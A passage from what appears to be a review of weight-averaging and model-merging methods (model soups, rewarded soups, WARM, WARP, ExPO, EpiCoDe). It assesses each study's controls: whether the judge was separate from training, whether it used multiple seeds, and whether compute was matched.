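| Judge separate from training and selection | yes | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Other abilities tested against the same control | yes | no | no | no | yes |

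Model soups do best, but that column describes image classifiers, which are scored against correct labels rather than by a judge. Rewarded soups were compared with controls that used several mixes of the rewards, and all the scores came from the reward models used in training. In the WARM experiments, PaLM-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the final summaries, although results with a separate control reward model supported the same conclusion. WARP tested several penalty strengths for its control but did not try a longer run, and it did not include the control in its ability benchmarks.

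ExPO is rated "partly" on the reward model because only one control, the full run with its own search for α, had the same help from it. Zheng and colleagues varied the learning rate and number of epochs only for the short run, kept β fixed throughout, and did a single training run at each length. They tested other abilities, but not refusals.

Few papers in this literature repeat their experiments with different random seeds. Tao and colleagues used ten seeds for EpiCoDe but did not include a longer training run as a control. The step-skipping experiments in reinforcement learning with checked answers come closer to a comparison at equal compute, although the compute used to choose a schedule is not counted.
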